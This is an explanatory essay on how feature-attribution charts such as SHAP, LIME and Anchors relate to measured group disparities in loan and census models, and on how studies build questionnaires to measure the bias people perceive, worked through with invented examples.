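# How people judge model bias from explanation charts, and how their judgements compare with measured unfairness

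## Explanations, group disparities and perceived bias

Explanation charts show which pieces of information counted for and against a machine-learning model's decision. Part of the demand for them is legal. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) note in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* that European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions, and that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. Researchers have also hoped that the charts would help people without technical training notice when a model is biased. Testing this requires comparing what a chart shows with how the model treats whole groups, and with what the viewer comes to believe.

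### One applicant and one model

Ana, an invented loan applicant, is a 29-year-old woman with a college degree who works 45 hours a week in sales. Her bank enters these details into a classifier, a program that uses patterns in past cases to sort new ones into categories, here "approve" and "refuse". The classifier uses five details, called features: age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed several hundred people a loan model with the same five features. Ana's classifier estimates the chance that she will repay as a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves anyone who scores 0.5 or above. Ana scores 0.44, so the bank refuses her.

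Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law generally prohibits discrimination. Bias that enters a model through the protected attribute itself is direct. If the bank deleted the sex column, the model could still be biased indirectly, through a proxy. For example, if women in the bank's records work fewer paid hours than men, weekly hours carry some information about sex, and a model that rewards long hours will tend to favour men. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject the policy of ignoring protected attributes ("fairness through unawareness") because the remaining features are often enough to predict them.

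### Reading an attribution chart

A local explanation concerns one decision, such as Ana's refusal, and leaves aside the model's behaviour overall. Many local explanations consist of feature attributions, numbers saying how far each feature pushed the score up or down. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a method whose attributions add up exactly:

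score = base value + push of feature 1 + push of feature 2 + …

The base value is the average score the model gives before it uses any information about the applicant. Ana's chart, which uses invented numbers, starts at this value and adds one bar at a time, from smallest to largest.

| Bar | Push | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.40 |
| Age: 29 | −0.03 | 0.37 |
| Occupation: sales | −0.04 | 0.33 |
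| Weekly hours: 45 | +0.08 | 0.41 |
| Sex: female | −0.12 | 0.29 |
| Education: college degree | +0.15 | 0.44 |

Her age and occupation each lower her score slightly. Her hours bring it back to roughly the average, her sex lowers it by more than her hours raised it, and her degree raises it to 0.44, still below the cutoff.

SHAP calculates each feature's push by revealing the applicant's features one at a time and crediting each with the resulting change in the expected score. The credit can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to people who have a degree and work long hours, and 0 to everyone else, and half of all applicants have each feature, independently. The base value is then 0.25. For someone with both, revealing the degree first raises the expected score to 0.5, and revealing the hours then raises it to 1, so the hours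 get twice the credit. In the reverse order, the degree gets twice the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.375. This averaging rule, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players.

The −0.12 beside Ana's sex on her chart compares her with the average applicant, not with a man. Suppose the bank's model adds up weighted features and gives a man 0.18 more than an otherwise identical woman, and suppose two-thirds of applicants are men. For such a model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's push as its weight times its distance from the average. Ana's push is therefore 0.18 × (0 − 2/3) = −0.12. A man with her age, job, hours and degree would get 0.18 × (1 − 2/3) = +0.06, score 0.62 and receive the loan. The gap between them is 0.18, which is 50% larger than the bar on Ana's chart.

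Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution depends on assumptions that viewers rarely see, including the choice of reference. They add that most methods measure associations relative to that reference, and that the results can be read as causal only under assumptions that rarely hold. The methods also disagree with one another. In one comparison the paper cites, of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features.

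### Six ways to draw the same decision

Ana's table is, in effect, a SHAP waterfall plot. The plot shows each push as a coloured bar, with increases in red pointing right and decreases in blue pointing left. The bars run from the base value at the bottom to the final score at the top. The units need checking because, according to SHAP's *waterfall plot* guide, the default scale for one common type of classifier is log-odds. On that scale, zero means an even chance and negative numbers mean less than that, so Ana's 0.44 would appear as about −0.24.

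A SHAP force plot shows the same numbers in a single horizontal bar. Red sections on the left represent features that raise the score, and blue sections on the right represent features that lower it. The two colours meet at the predicted score, with the largest effects closest to that point.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It generates many altered versions of Ana's data, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the versions that resemble her. LIME displays the formula's weights as bars on either side of a centre line, beside a small chart of the probabilities of approval and refusal. The formula holds only for applicants similar to Ana, so a feature that matters little in it may matter a great deal across all applicants, and vice versa.

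The software package ELI5 prints a table with green rows at the top for features that raised the score and red rows at the bottom for those that lowered it. Some classifiers are built from decision trees, which reach a score through a series of yes-or-no splits. For these classifiers, ELI5's *LightGBM* documentation describes following the applicant's path through each tree and crediting each feature with the change in score at its split. The contributions sum to the model's output score, which is not itself a probability.

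A ceteris-paribus profile ("other things equal") replaces the pushes with a small graph for each feature, showing what the score would be if only that feature changed. Ana's graph for sex would have two bars, 0.44 for female and 0.62 for male, so a viewer could directly compare her with an otherwise identical man. However, the viewer must judge how important each feature is from how far its line or bars rise and fall. The textbook chapter *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* warns that when features are correlated, the method can describe impossible cases, such as a tiny apartment with a very large number of rooms.

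Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule instead of numbers. The rule is meant to keep the prediction the same whatever the values of the other features. One rule for a lending model is, in substance, that if the credit score is 649 or less, the model predicts a bad loan. A rule's precision is the share of cases fitting it that get the same prediction, which Ribeiro and colleagues required to be 95%. Its coverage is the share of all cases that fit it.

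### Measuring a disparity between groups

These six charts are all for one applicant, so they don't show the approval rate for men or for women. A measured disparity is a difference between groups in a model's decisions or errors, so computing one requires data on many applicants. Suppose the bank scores 100 men and 100 women and later learns who would have repaid.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
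| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approved among those who would default | 4 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Approved in total | 52 (52%) | 38 (38%) |

The share of each group that would repay is its base rate, here 60% for men and 40% for women. Three standard measures apply to this table:

- Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups. The model fails it by 14 percentage points.
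- Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires the same approval rate among people who would repay. The model passes, at 80% each.
- Equal error rates, which the technical literature calls equalized odds, requires this and also the same approval rate among people who would default. The model passes again, at 10%.

The two measures that the model passes can also give different results. If the bank approved 16 of the defaulting men instead of 4, equal opportunity would still hold, but error rates would differ widely.

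An auditor using the four-fifths rule would suspect that the model in the table is unfair. The rule, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces to US employment law, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact, and the women's rate is 73% of the men's. An auditor who compared only error rates would find nothing wrong. The bank could satisfy the first auditor by approving 14 more women, for example the 8 remaining who would repay and 6 who would default. Approval rates would then match at 52%, but the bank would approve all the women who would repay and only 80% of such men, as well as 20% of defaulting women and 10% of defaulting men.

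Simple algebra shows why the conflict is hard to escape. A group's approval rate is a weighted average of its rate among repayers and its rate among defaulters, with the base rate as the weight. If both of those rates are equal across groups, then

gap in approvals = (rate among repayers − rate among defaulters) × gap in base rates

In the table, the gap is (0.80 − 0.10) × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.14, the 14 points above. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which makes it useless. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach this result and give a hypothetical mortgage example with 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. Their classifier satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds by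 approving 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group.

People disagree about which measure should take priority, and each has a known weakness. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets a bank pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other as long as the percentages match, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that equal opportunity can hold while one group remains much less represented among those selected. Measuring it also requires knowing who would have repaid, which a bank seldom learns about people it turned away.

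The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a US defendant will reoffend, was about a similar choice. Bargh and colleagues recount that its designers wanted its risk labels to be equally reliable for each group. A later analysis compared errors instead, and found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants.

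Measured unfairness always depends on both the measure and the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a case where researchers resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The disparity then seemed to disappear under the usual measures, but it was still about 10% when measured with data from an audit study.

### Perceived bias, and how to size a difference in it

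Perceived bias is how biased a person says a model is when asked one or more set questions. The answer reflects a belief, which need not match the person's own interest. Binns and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people can lose out from a decision and still think it just. The wording of the questions matters a good deal. Kaufman and colleagues added up answers to four yes-or-no items, while other researchers ask for a single fairness rating. Daish and colleagues complain that without a standard method, it is hard to compare results even between studies of the same thing.

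To compare ratings under two charts, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Suppose people who see one chart rate a model's bias at 5.0 out of 10 on average, people who see another rate it at 5.5, and individual ratings typically lie about 2 points from their average. Then d is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. Dividing by the spread shows how large the half-point difference is relative to how much individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a random viewer of the second chart gives a higher rating than a random viewer of the first about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Kaufman and colleagues describe a d of 0.22 as small, 0.68 as medium and 1.26 as large, which correspond to roughly 56%, 68% and 81% on the same assumption. A negative d means that the average went down.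 With enough participants, even a very small d can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

Even specialists can be quick to judge a model's bias from an explanation. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues examined rules for a model that predicts rearrest, one of which began with "male" and "black". They concluded that the model would be unfair for bail decisions because race and gender featured so prominently. They may well have been right, but they based this on the presence of two features in some rules and didn't compare decisions or errors between groups. Hardt and colleagues' measures, by contrast, use only decisions, outcomes and group membership, and don't take the model's features into account. Explanation charts describe single decisions, disparities describe groups, and ratings describe what people believe, so the three may not agree.

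## What an explanation can show about a disparity between groups

Simple arithmetic links the attribution charts of individual applicants to a disparity between groups. SHAP attributions add up to the score for every applicant, so they also add up, on average, for any group of applicants:

average score of men = base value + men's average push from feature 1 + men's average push from feature 2 + …

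The same holds for women. Subtracting one line from the other removes the base value, which is the same for everyone:

gap in average score = sum over all features of (men's average push − women's average push)

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the gap. At Ana's bank, the sex bars were −0.12 for women and +0.06 for men, so sex contributes 0.06 − (−0.12) = 0.18. If half the applicants were men instead of two-thirds, the bars would be −0.09 and +0.09, but the contribution would still be 0.18.

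Lundberg proposed this decomposition in 2020. SHAP's tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* applies it to 10,000 simulated loan applicants. Men and women in the simulation are equally likely to default, so any gap in their predicted risk comes from a fault in the data or the model. In one run, the simulation under-reports women's incomes by up to $30,000. The model then rates women as riskier, and the decomposition attributes the gap to reported income. In another run, the simulation leaves some of women's defaults out of the training data. No gap appears, because none of the model's four features is correlated with sex and the model can't reproduce the error. When the simulation adds a proxy for sex, a score for purchases from "brand X", a gap appears and the decomposition attributes it to that score.

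The decomposition shows which features contribute to a gap, but not whether the gap is justified. If women in the data really earned less, reported income would contribute to the gap just as it does when the simulation misreports their incomes. According to SHAP's tutorial, the explanation alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

*Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) divides the parity gap among the features. Its method gives each person's score a positive weight in one group and a negative weight in the other, chosen so that the weighted average over everyone equals the gap. It then calculates Shapley values for the weighted scores. Because Shapley values scale with the quantity they divide, each feature's share is the difference between the groups in its average contribution to the score, as in Lundberg's version. The method also extends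 to other fairness measures, including equalized odds.

### Three models and one sex bar

Consider two groups of equal size, A and B, and a model that can use two features. Sex is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B. Full-time work is 1 for 90% of A and 10% of B, and 0 for everyone else. Three possible models are:

- Model 1: score = 0.4 + 0.2 × sex
- Model 2: score = 0.4 + 0.25 × full-time work
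- Model 3: score = 0.5 − 0.2 × sex + 0.25 × full-time work

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in A | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| Average score in B | 0.400 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
| Gap (A − B) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Contribution of sex | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Contribution of full-time work | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sex bar for a member of A | +0.10 | none | −0.10 |
| Sex bar for a member of B | −0.10 | none | +0.10 |

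Model 1 is directly biased, and its charts show this. Model 2 does not use sex, so its charts have no sex bar. But it rewards full-time work, which is much more common in A, and this indirectly produces the same gap of 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.20. Model 3 gives the same reward for full-time work but takes 0.2 off the score of everyone in A. The two effects cancel, so the groups have equal averages even though every chart has a sex bar as large as in model 1.

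A viewer who treats a sex bar as the sign of a gap is therefore right about model 1 and wrong about the other two. The bar is a much better guide to individual fairness, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines as similar outcomes for similar people. Under model 3, a full-time worker scores 0.55 in group A and 0.75 in group B. If only full-time work ought to count, models 1 and 3 are unfair and model 2 is fair. The sex bars suggest the same in all three cases, so they are good evidence of direct bias, though poor evidence of the total gap.

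Both misleading patterns also appear in models trained on real data. Begley and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and found a demographic parity gap of 0.193 between men and women. They compared it with a version whose output didn't depend on sex. As in model 2, the attribution for sex was zero, but the gap was still 0.184, and the two versions made the same prediction in more than 98% of test cases. Marital status and family relationship contributed more to the gap than in the original model. The researchers also corrected the original model to reduce the gap, and the result resembled model 3, with the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offsetting those of marital status and the other features.

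Begley and colleagues cite earlier evidence that developers can make standard explanations hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. Even when the chart's bar for sex is uninformative, the features' contributions to a gap between groups must still add up to that gap, so their total remains informative.

Even the missing sex bar in model 2 depends on a technical choice. SHAP calculates a push using the expected score when only some of a person's features are known. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to fill in the rest. The interventional method, SHAP's usual default, draws the unknown features from the whole population, so a feature that the model doesn't use always gets zero. The observational method draws them from people who share the known features. Full-time work is likely in A, so knowing that someone belongs to A raises model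 2's expected score from 0.525 to 0.625, and sex gets some of the credit. For the same model and a full-time worker in A, the interventional chart shows +0.125 for full-time work and nothing for sex, while the observational chart shows +0.075 for full-time work and +0.05 for sex. If the bank dropped the sex column, neither method would show a sex bar.

### What equal contributions prove

Each score is the sum of the features' contributions, so if every feature has the same average contribution in both groups, the groups have the same average score. Two groups can also have the same average score when the features' average contributions differ, because the differences can cancel, as they do in model 3.

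SHAP's tutorial includes a less contrived case of cancellation. The simulation under-reports women's job histories, which makes them look riskier, and also under-reports their defaults, which makes them look safer. The model's output shows no measurable disparity, but the decomposition shows both errors. Women who haven't shopped at brand X still get lower credit scores than they should, because the first error lowers their scores and the second doesn't raise them. Adding sex to the model's features moves all of the disparity assigned to the brand X score to sex, but leaves the disparity assigned to job history where it was. This suggests that the brand X disparity came from faulty default records and the job history disparity from the job history data.

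Averages can also hide differences in how scores are spread. Mougan and colleagues prove that two groups can have different score distributions even when every feature's pushes are distributed the same way in both. They also prove that equal score distributions don't guarantee equal distributions of pushes.

Their proof that equal pushes don't guarantee equal outcomes amounts to an example with two fair coins. Each coin is a feature, worth 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the score is the first coin minus the second. Group A contains the cases where the coins match, and group B those where they differ. Each coin lands heads half the time in both groups, so each feature's pushes have the same distribution in A as in B. Yet every score in A is 0, while half of those in B are 1 and half are −1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model would approve nobody in A and half of B, even though the average score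 and each feature's average push are the same in both groups.

For the opposite case, Mougan and colleagues use a model that adds two features. In one group, the first feature lies between −3 and −1 and the second averages 2. In the other group, the two features swap distributions. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, but each feature's contribution to them differs.

A stricter condition, which Mougan and colleagues call equal treatment, does guarantee equal score distributions. It requires each person's pushes, taken together, to have the same distribution in both groups. The coin model fails this condition because the two pushes always cancel in A and always reinforce each other in B. To test for equal treatment, the researchers train a second classifier to guess a person's group from the attributions. They measure its success by the probability that it ranks a random member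 of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), reports 36 such comparisons between racial groups, using four prediction tasks built from US census data. In every comparison, the classifier identified the group better from attributions than from scores. For a model predicting whether someone commutes for more than 20 minutes, the classifier's success at distinguishing Asian from Black people was 0.677 using attributions, but only 0.502 using scores. For a model predicting employment, the figures for one pair of groups were 0.744 and 0.524. In both cases, an audit of the scores alone would have found almost no difference between the groups.

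Whether these differences are unfair is less clear. Groups that differ in education will have different attributions for education under any model that uses it, which violates equal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard propose comparing explanations only among people who are alike in every feature relevant to the task. Model 2 fails the unconditional test but would pass this one if full-time work is relevant. In their survey of more than 300 publications, they also warn of the opposite mistake, which is to overlook different reasoning because the outcomes are equal. In their hypothetical example, a model approves two loan applicants who differ only in their group, but it penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. They argue that explanations produced after a model has been trained can't certify that its reasoning is fair.

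### From scores to decisions

An approval rate depends on how many people clear the cutoff, which an average score doesn't reveal. *FairSHAP* (2025) distinguishes classical demographic parity from a looser version that compares average scores. Model 3 always satisfies the looser version. In group A, 90% of people score 0.55 and the rest 0.30, while in group B, 10% score 0.75 and the rest 0.50. Its approval rates therefore depend heavily on where the bank sets the cutoff:

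| Approve scores of at least | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.52 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 10% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.52 turns a 10-point advantage for B into an 80-point advantage for A, even though the scores and explanations stay the same.

The gap that Begley and colleagues decompose equals the gap in decisions only if the classifier decides at random, approving each applicant with a probability equal to their score. It would approve an applicant like Ana, who scores 0.44, 44% of the time. Banks with a fixed cutoff don't decide this way. SHAP's simulation is even less directly related to decisions, because it measures the gap in log-odds.

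Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, deal with the problem by decomposing rates calculated from yes-or-no decisions. They used the same census task as Begley and colleagues, with a classifier based on age, education, weekly hours and marital status, and measured equal opportunity. Among people who really earned more than $50,000, the classifier correctly identified men about 24 percentage points more often than women. Age contributed 21.5 points to this gap, weekly hours 14 and education 3, although the last figure could be due to chance. Marital status contributed −15 points, so it narrowed the gap. (The paper states these results as multiples of 50%, the rate expected from guessing.)

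In the census model that Begley and colleagues examined, by contrast, marital status was a major source of the demographic parity gap. The two analyses used different models and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but they show why it is risky to call a feature "the source of the bias" without naming the disparity. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also note that features' contributions to a gap in decisions can cancel out, as they can for a gap in scores, so a classifier that passes a fairness test may still rely on features that favour different groups.

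### What a few charts can show

People who look at explanation charts usually see a few individual cases, without the group averages that the decomposition needs. How much they can work out depends on how the bias enters the model. If the model only adds up weighted features, as the one at Ana's bank does, they can measure direct bias from one man's chart and one woman's chart by taking the difference between the two bars for sex.

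Indirect bias is harder to see in a chart because it also depends on how common a feature is in each group. If half of each group worked full time, instead of 90% of A and 10% of B, Model 2 would have no gap. Its charts would still look the same, with a base value of 0.525 and a bar of +0.125 for each full-time worker and −0.125 for everyone else. Only the number of people in each group with each kind of chart would change, so a viewer would have to know or estimate those numbers to notice the difference.

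Estimating them takes more cases than most people will look at. Suppose a model approves 24% of men and 1.4% of women, as a loan model in one experiment on perceived bias did, and a viewer sees three men and three women drawn at random. The probabilities below are an original calculation, not a published result. The chance that the viewer sees no approvals at all is

0.76³ × 0.986³ ≈ 0.42

If the model instead approved 12.7% of both groups, the chance of six refusals would be 0.873⁶ ≈ 0.44. Six refusals are therefore almost equally likely under a very unequal model and a perfectly equal one, so a viewer can learn almost nothing from them about whether the model is unequal. At least one approval among the men and none among the women would suggest inequality more strongly. This happens about 54% of the time with the unequal model, but also about 22% of the time with the equal one.

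A larger sample is much more likely to include approvals. With 30 men and 30 women, the chance that the unequal model would approve no one is less than 0.02%. Researchers can also pick cases by hand to make sure viewers see some approvals, but the mix of decisions then reflects their selection and can't be used to estimate the model's approval rates.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

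The explanations so far have matched the model exactly, but LIME's local formulas generally don't. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether fidelity, the degree to which an explanation reproduces the model's output, differs between groups. On each of four datasets, they trained a logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the features, and a more complex neural network. They then checked how often LIME's formula gave the same yes-or-no answer as the model. The table gives the average difference between groups in percentage points.

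| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The differences were small for logistic regression, perhaps because LIME's formula has a similar form, and large for two of the four neural networks. In the bar exam data, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average for everyone, so the average alone would have been a misleading measure of this group's explanations. When the researchers summarised each whole model with a single simpler one instead of using LIME, they also found differences of up to 7.4 points between groups. The group with the least faithful explanations wasn't always the minority.

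SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used all the features, which is expected because its attributions then add up exactly to the score. A gap appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to some of the features, and LIME's gaps also tended to grow with fewer features. This matters for charts meant for the public, which often leave out features to stay readable.

Low fidelity for one group doesn't necessarily distort the apparent disparity between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the parity gap in the explanations differs from the model's own gap by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. If LIME's formulas overstated women's scores by 0.05 on average and got men's right, a true gap of 0.20 in men's favour would look like 0.15. For the neural network that predicted income, the average error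 differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes, even though the rate at which the formula matched the model's answer differed by 20.6 points. Averaging over all the explanations would therefore have shown roughly the right gap, although any single explanation was much more likely to be unfaithful for one sex than for the other.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to narrow the fidelity gaps by retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong. This helped with the neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps remained. They also simulated law school admissions and found that decisions were less accurate for disadvantaged groups when the explanations were less faithful for those groups. The decision-makers were simulated too, so the result shows how unfaithful explanations could cause harm, but not how often they would mislead real people.

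Even perfectly faithful explanations may not serve everyone equally. Popoola and Sheppard call it epistemic fairness when all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them. They argue that equal attributions are necessary for this but not sufficient, and that no existing metric measures how accessible explanations are to different groups.

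## How ratings of perceived bias are built

Researchers measure perceived bias with different kinds of questions. Some are about the features a model uses, some about how it treats different groups, and some simply about whether it is fair. As a result, whether two people get the same score does not reliably show whether they hold the same belief.

### Four questions in seven scenarios

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, each participant saw seven scenarios about the same loan model. Three had a male applicant, three had a female applicant, and one compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different decisions. After each scenario, participants answered four yes-or-no questions about bias.

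| Item | Answer that adds a point | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you think this model includes potentially discriminating factors?" | Yes | Features |
| The model "uses all of the features that it should use" | No | Features |
| The model "does not use any unnecessary features" | No | Features |
| "This model is fair." | No | Fairness in general |

With one point per answer, the maximum score is 4 per scenario and 28 in total. The paper doesn't state a maximum, but the average scores for its six charts range from 10.5 to 15.0, which is consistent with a maximum of 28.

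Three of the four items are about the model's inputs, and none is about approval rates or errors for men and women. A participant can object to unequal outcomes only by denying that the model is fair. Someone with only that objection would score 7 out of 28, however strongly they felt about it. Someone who saw no discrimination but thought a bank should also consider credit history would get the same score, because the model's five features didn't include it.

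The word "potentially" makes it easy to answer "yes". A model with sex among its features arguably includes a potentially discriminating factor even if it gives sex no weight. A careful participant could therefore answer "yes" about a model that approves men and women at the same rate. Kaufman and colleagues report that the mere presence of sex and age led some people to see even their fairer model as discriminatory.

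Adding up scores across the scenarios creates another problem. The four items are about the model, which stays the same, so anyone with a settled opinion gives the same four answers seven times. The total also doesn't show whether participants changed their minds. A participant who finds nothing wrong in six scenarios but objects on every item in the last one scores only 4 points, despite being convinced by then that the model is biased.

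Because the total mixes several complaints, a difference in scores between two charts can be hard to interpret. Suppose one chart led an extra 30 in every 100 viewers to think that the model left out something important. The average score would rise by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, nearly half of the 4.5 points between the highest and lowest averages in the experiment, even if nobody's opinion about discrimination changed. Results for each item would show whether something like this happened, but the paper reports the bias score only as a total.

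### Kinds of fairness and the questions about them

Research on fairness in the workplace offers a way to sort these questions. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies of how people judge automated decisions, and they describe four dimensions from that research:

- Distributive fairness concerns who gets what, such as whether Ana's bank lends to women as readily as to men. The standard may be equality, need, or what each person has contributed.
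- Procedural fairness concerns how the system reaches its decisions, such as whether the bank applies the same criteria to everyone and lets Ana challenge the result.
- Informational fairness concerns transparency, such as whether Ana gets an explanation.
- Interpersonal fairness, when applied to algorithms, concerns whether the system respects privacy and avoids using protected data, such as Ana's sex.

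A gap in approval rates is distributive. Kaufman and colleagues' items about features are procedural in a narrow sense that Starke and colleagues found in some computer science studies. In those studies, a fair procedure is simply one with acceptable inputs. However, using Ana's sex would be interpersonal by the definitions above, so researchers can disagree about which dimension a question about sex belongs to.

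In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed 160 people predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend. After each of six cases, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a single statement, "How the software made the prediction was fair". The statement is about procedure, so someone could disagree because the software used race, without having an opinion on how its errors differed between Black and white defendants.

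In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), participants judged ten loan applicants with a model's help and then rated the statement "The AI system was fair across different genders" on a five-point scale. They also ticked their reasons for disagreeing with the model, with unfairness to applicants of different genders as one option, and marked any features that might have led to gender bias. These answers can distinguish two people who both call the model unfair but blame different features. In some versions of the study, the profiles gave each applicant's university but not their gender, so participants had to rate fairness across genders when they could only guess each applicant's gender.

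Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, based four seven-point items on this work. The items covered fairness by race, fairness by gender, overall bias and overall ethics. They analysed each item separately, and only the race item differed significantly between the groups in their experiment. An average of all four might have hidden that difference. But separate items for race and gender can miss bias against a combination of the two, such as that of the model in this study, which predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass.

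In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) studied a system that recognises facial expressions. They asked 769 people in three experiments whether the system treated every racial group equally, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Participants judged the system from its training images and, in some cases, its performance, not from explanation charts. Equal treatment could mean that the system handles every face in the same way, or that it works equally well for every group. A system that applies one procedure to everyone but makes more mistakes with some groups meets only the first definition.

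*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) presents a survey for Bangladesh that covers five everyday systems, including beauty filters and ride-sharing apps. In one scenario, an app charges two friends 320 and 250 taka for the same trip. Respondents mark the pricing as fair or unfair, tick their reasons, and rate how much the difference harms them personally, which separates fairness from self-interest. Two other questions describe the same 20% price rise, once for an urgent trip to hospital and once for a casual visit, so comparing the answers can show how much context matters. The questionnaire doesn't combine the answers into a score.

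### Two people under three instruments

Leo, an imaginary participant, sees a bar for sex on every chart of a loan model and disapproves of the model using sex. But he believes the model approves men and women equally often, because other features offset the effect of sex, and he considers a model with equal outcomes fair overall. On Kaufman and colleagues' items, he says the model includes a potentially discriminating factor and an unnecessary feature, but that it uses everything it should and is fair. He scores 2 points per scenario, or 14 in total. He gives Dodge and colleagues' statement about process a 2 out of 7, and he strongly agrees with Goyal and colleagues' statement about genders.

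Mia sees charts for a different model, which doesn't use sex. She is happy with all its features and how it combines them, but she believes it approves far fewer women because it rewards full-time work. Her only objection is that the model isn't fair, so she scores 7 out of 28. She gives the statement about process a 6 out of 7 and strongly disagrees with the one about genders.

The table converts their invented answers to a scale from 0 (no perceived bias) to 100 (the most the instrument can record).

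| Instrument | Leo | Mia |
|---|---|---|
| Four yes-or-no items (Kaufman and colleagues) | 50 | 25 |
| Fairness of how the software made the prediction (Dodge and colleagues) | 83 | 17 |
| Fairness across genders (Goyal and colleagues) | 0 | 100 |

Leo appears to perceive more bias than Mia on Kaufman and colleagues' score and Dodge and colleagues' rating, but less on Goyal and colleagues' rating. If Leo and Mia are right about their models, only Leo's satisfies demographic parity. In this example, only Goyal and colleagues' rating, which is about genders, matches the measured disparity. The other two depend on whether sex appears on the chart.

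The scores also depend on how each person understands the words. If Leo thought that using sex was enough to make a model unfair, he would score 21 out of 28 instead of 14, even though his beliefs about how the model works would be the same. If Mia considered full-time work a "potentially discriminating factor", her score would double to 14.

### What free text, choices and decisions can add

A rating doesn't show the reasons behind it. Dodge and colleagues also asked people to explain their ratings. The answers concerned general trust in machine learning, the features used, missing features, the prediction process and problems with the data. One participant considered the algorithm "fair and impartial" but objected to its use of age and race, two opinions that a single number can't record separately.

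The same rating can also reflect different moral views. A third of Dodge and colleagues' participants considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime. A high fairness rating from one of them could mean that they hadn't noticed the software's use of race, or that they had noticed and didn't mind. The researchers could take this into account because they had separately measured participants' views on using race.

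Free-text comments can also show whether people understand what is wrong with a model. Correll and colleagues coded their participants' comments and found that 12 of the 28 people who saw the least explanatory information mentioned possible problems with race or gender. But of all 83 participants, only three partially understood what drove the predictions, and none fully understood it. From a low fairness rating alone, researchers could not tell whether someone had worked out the model's rule or distrusted algorithms in general.

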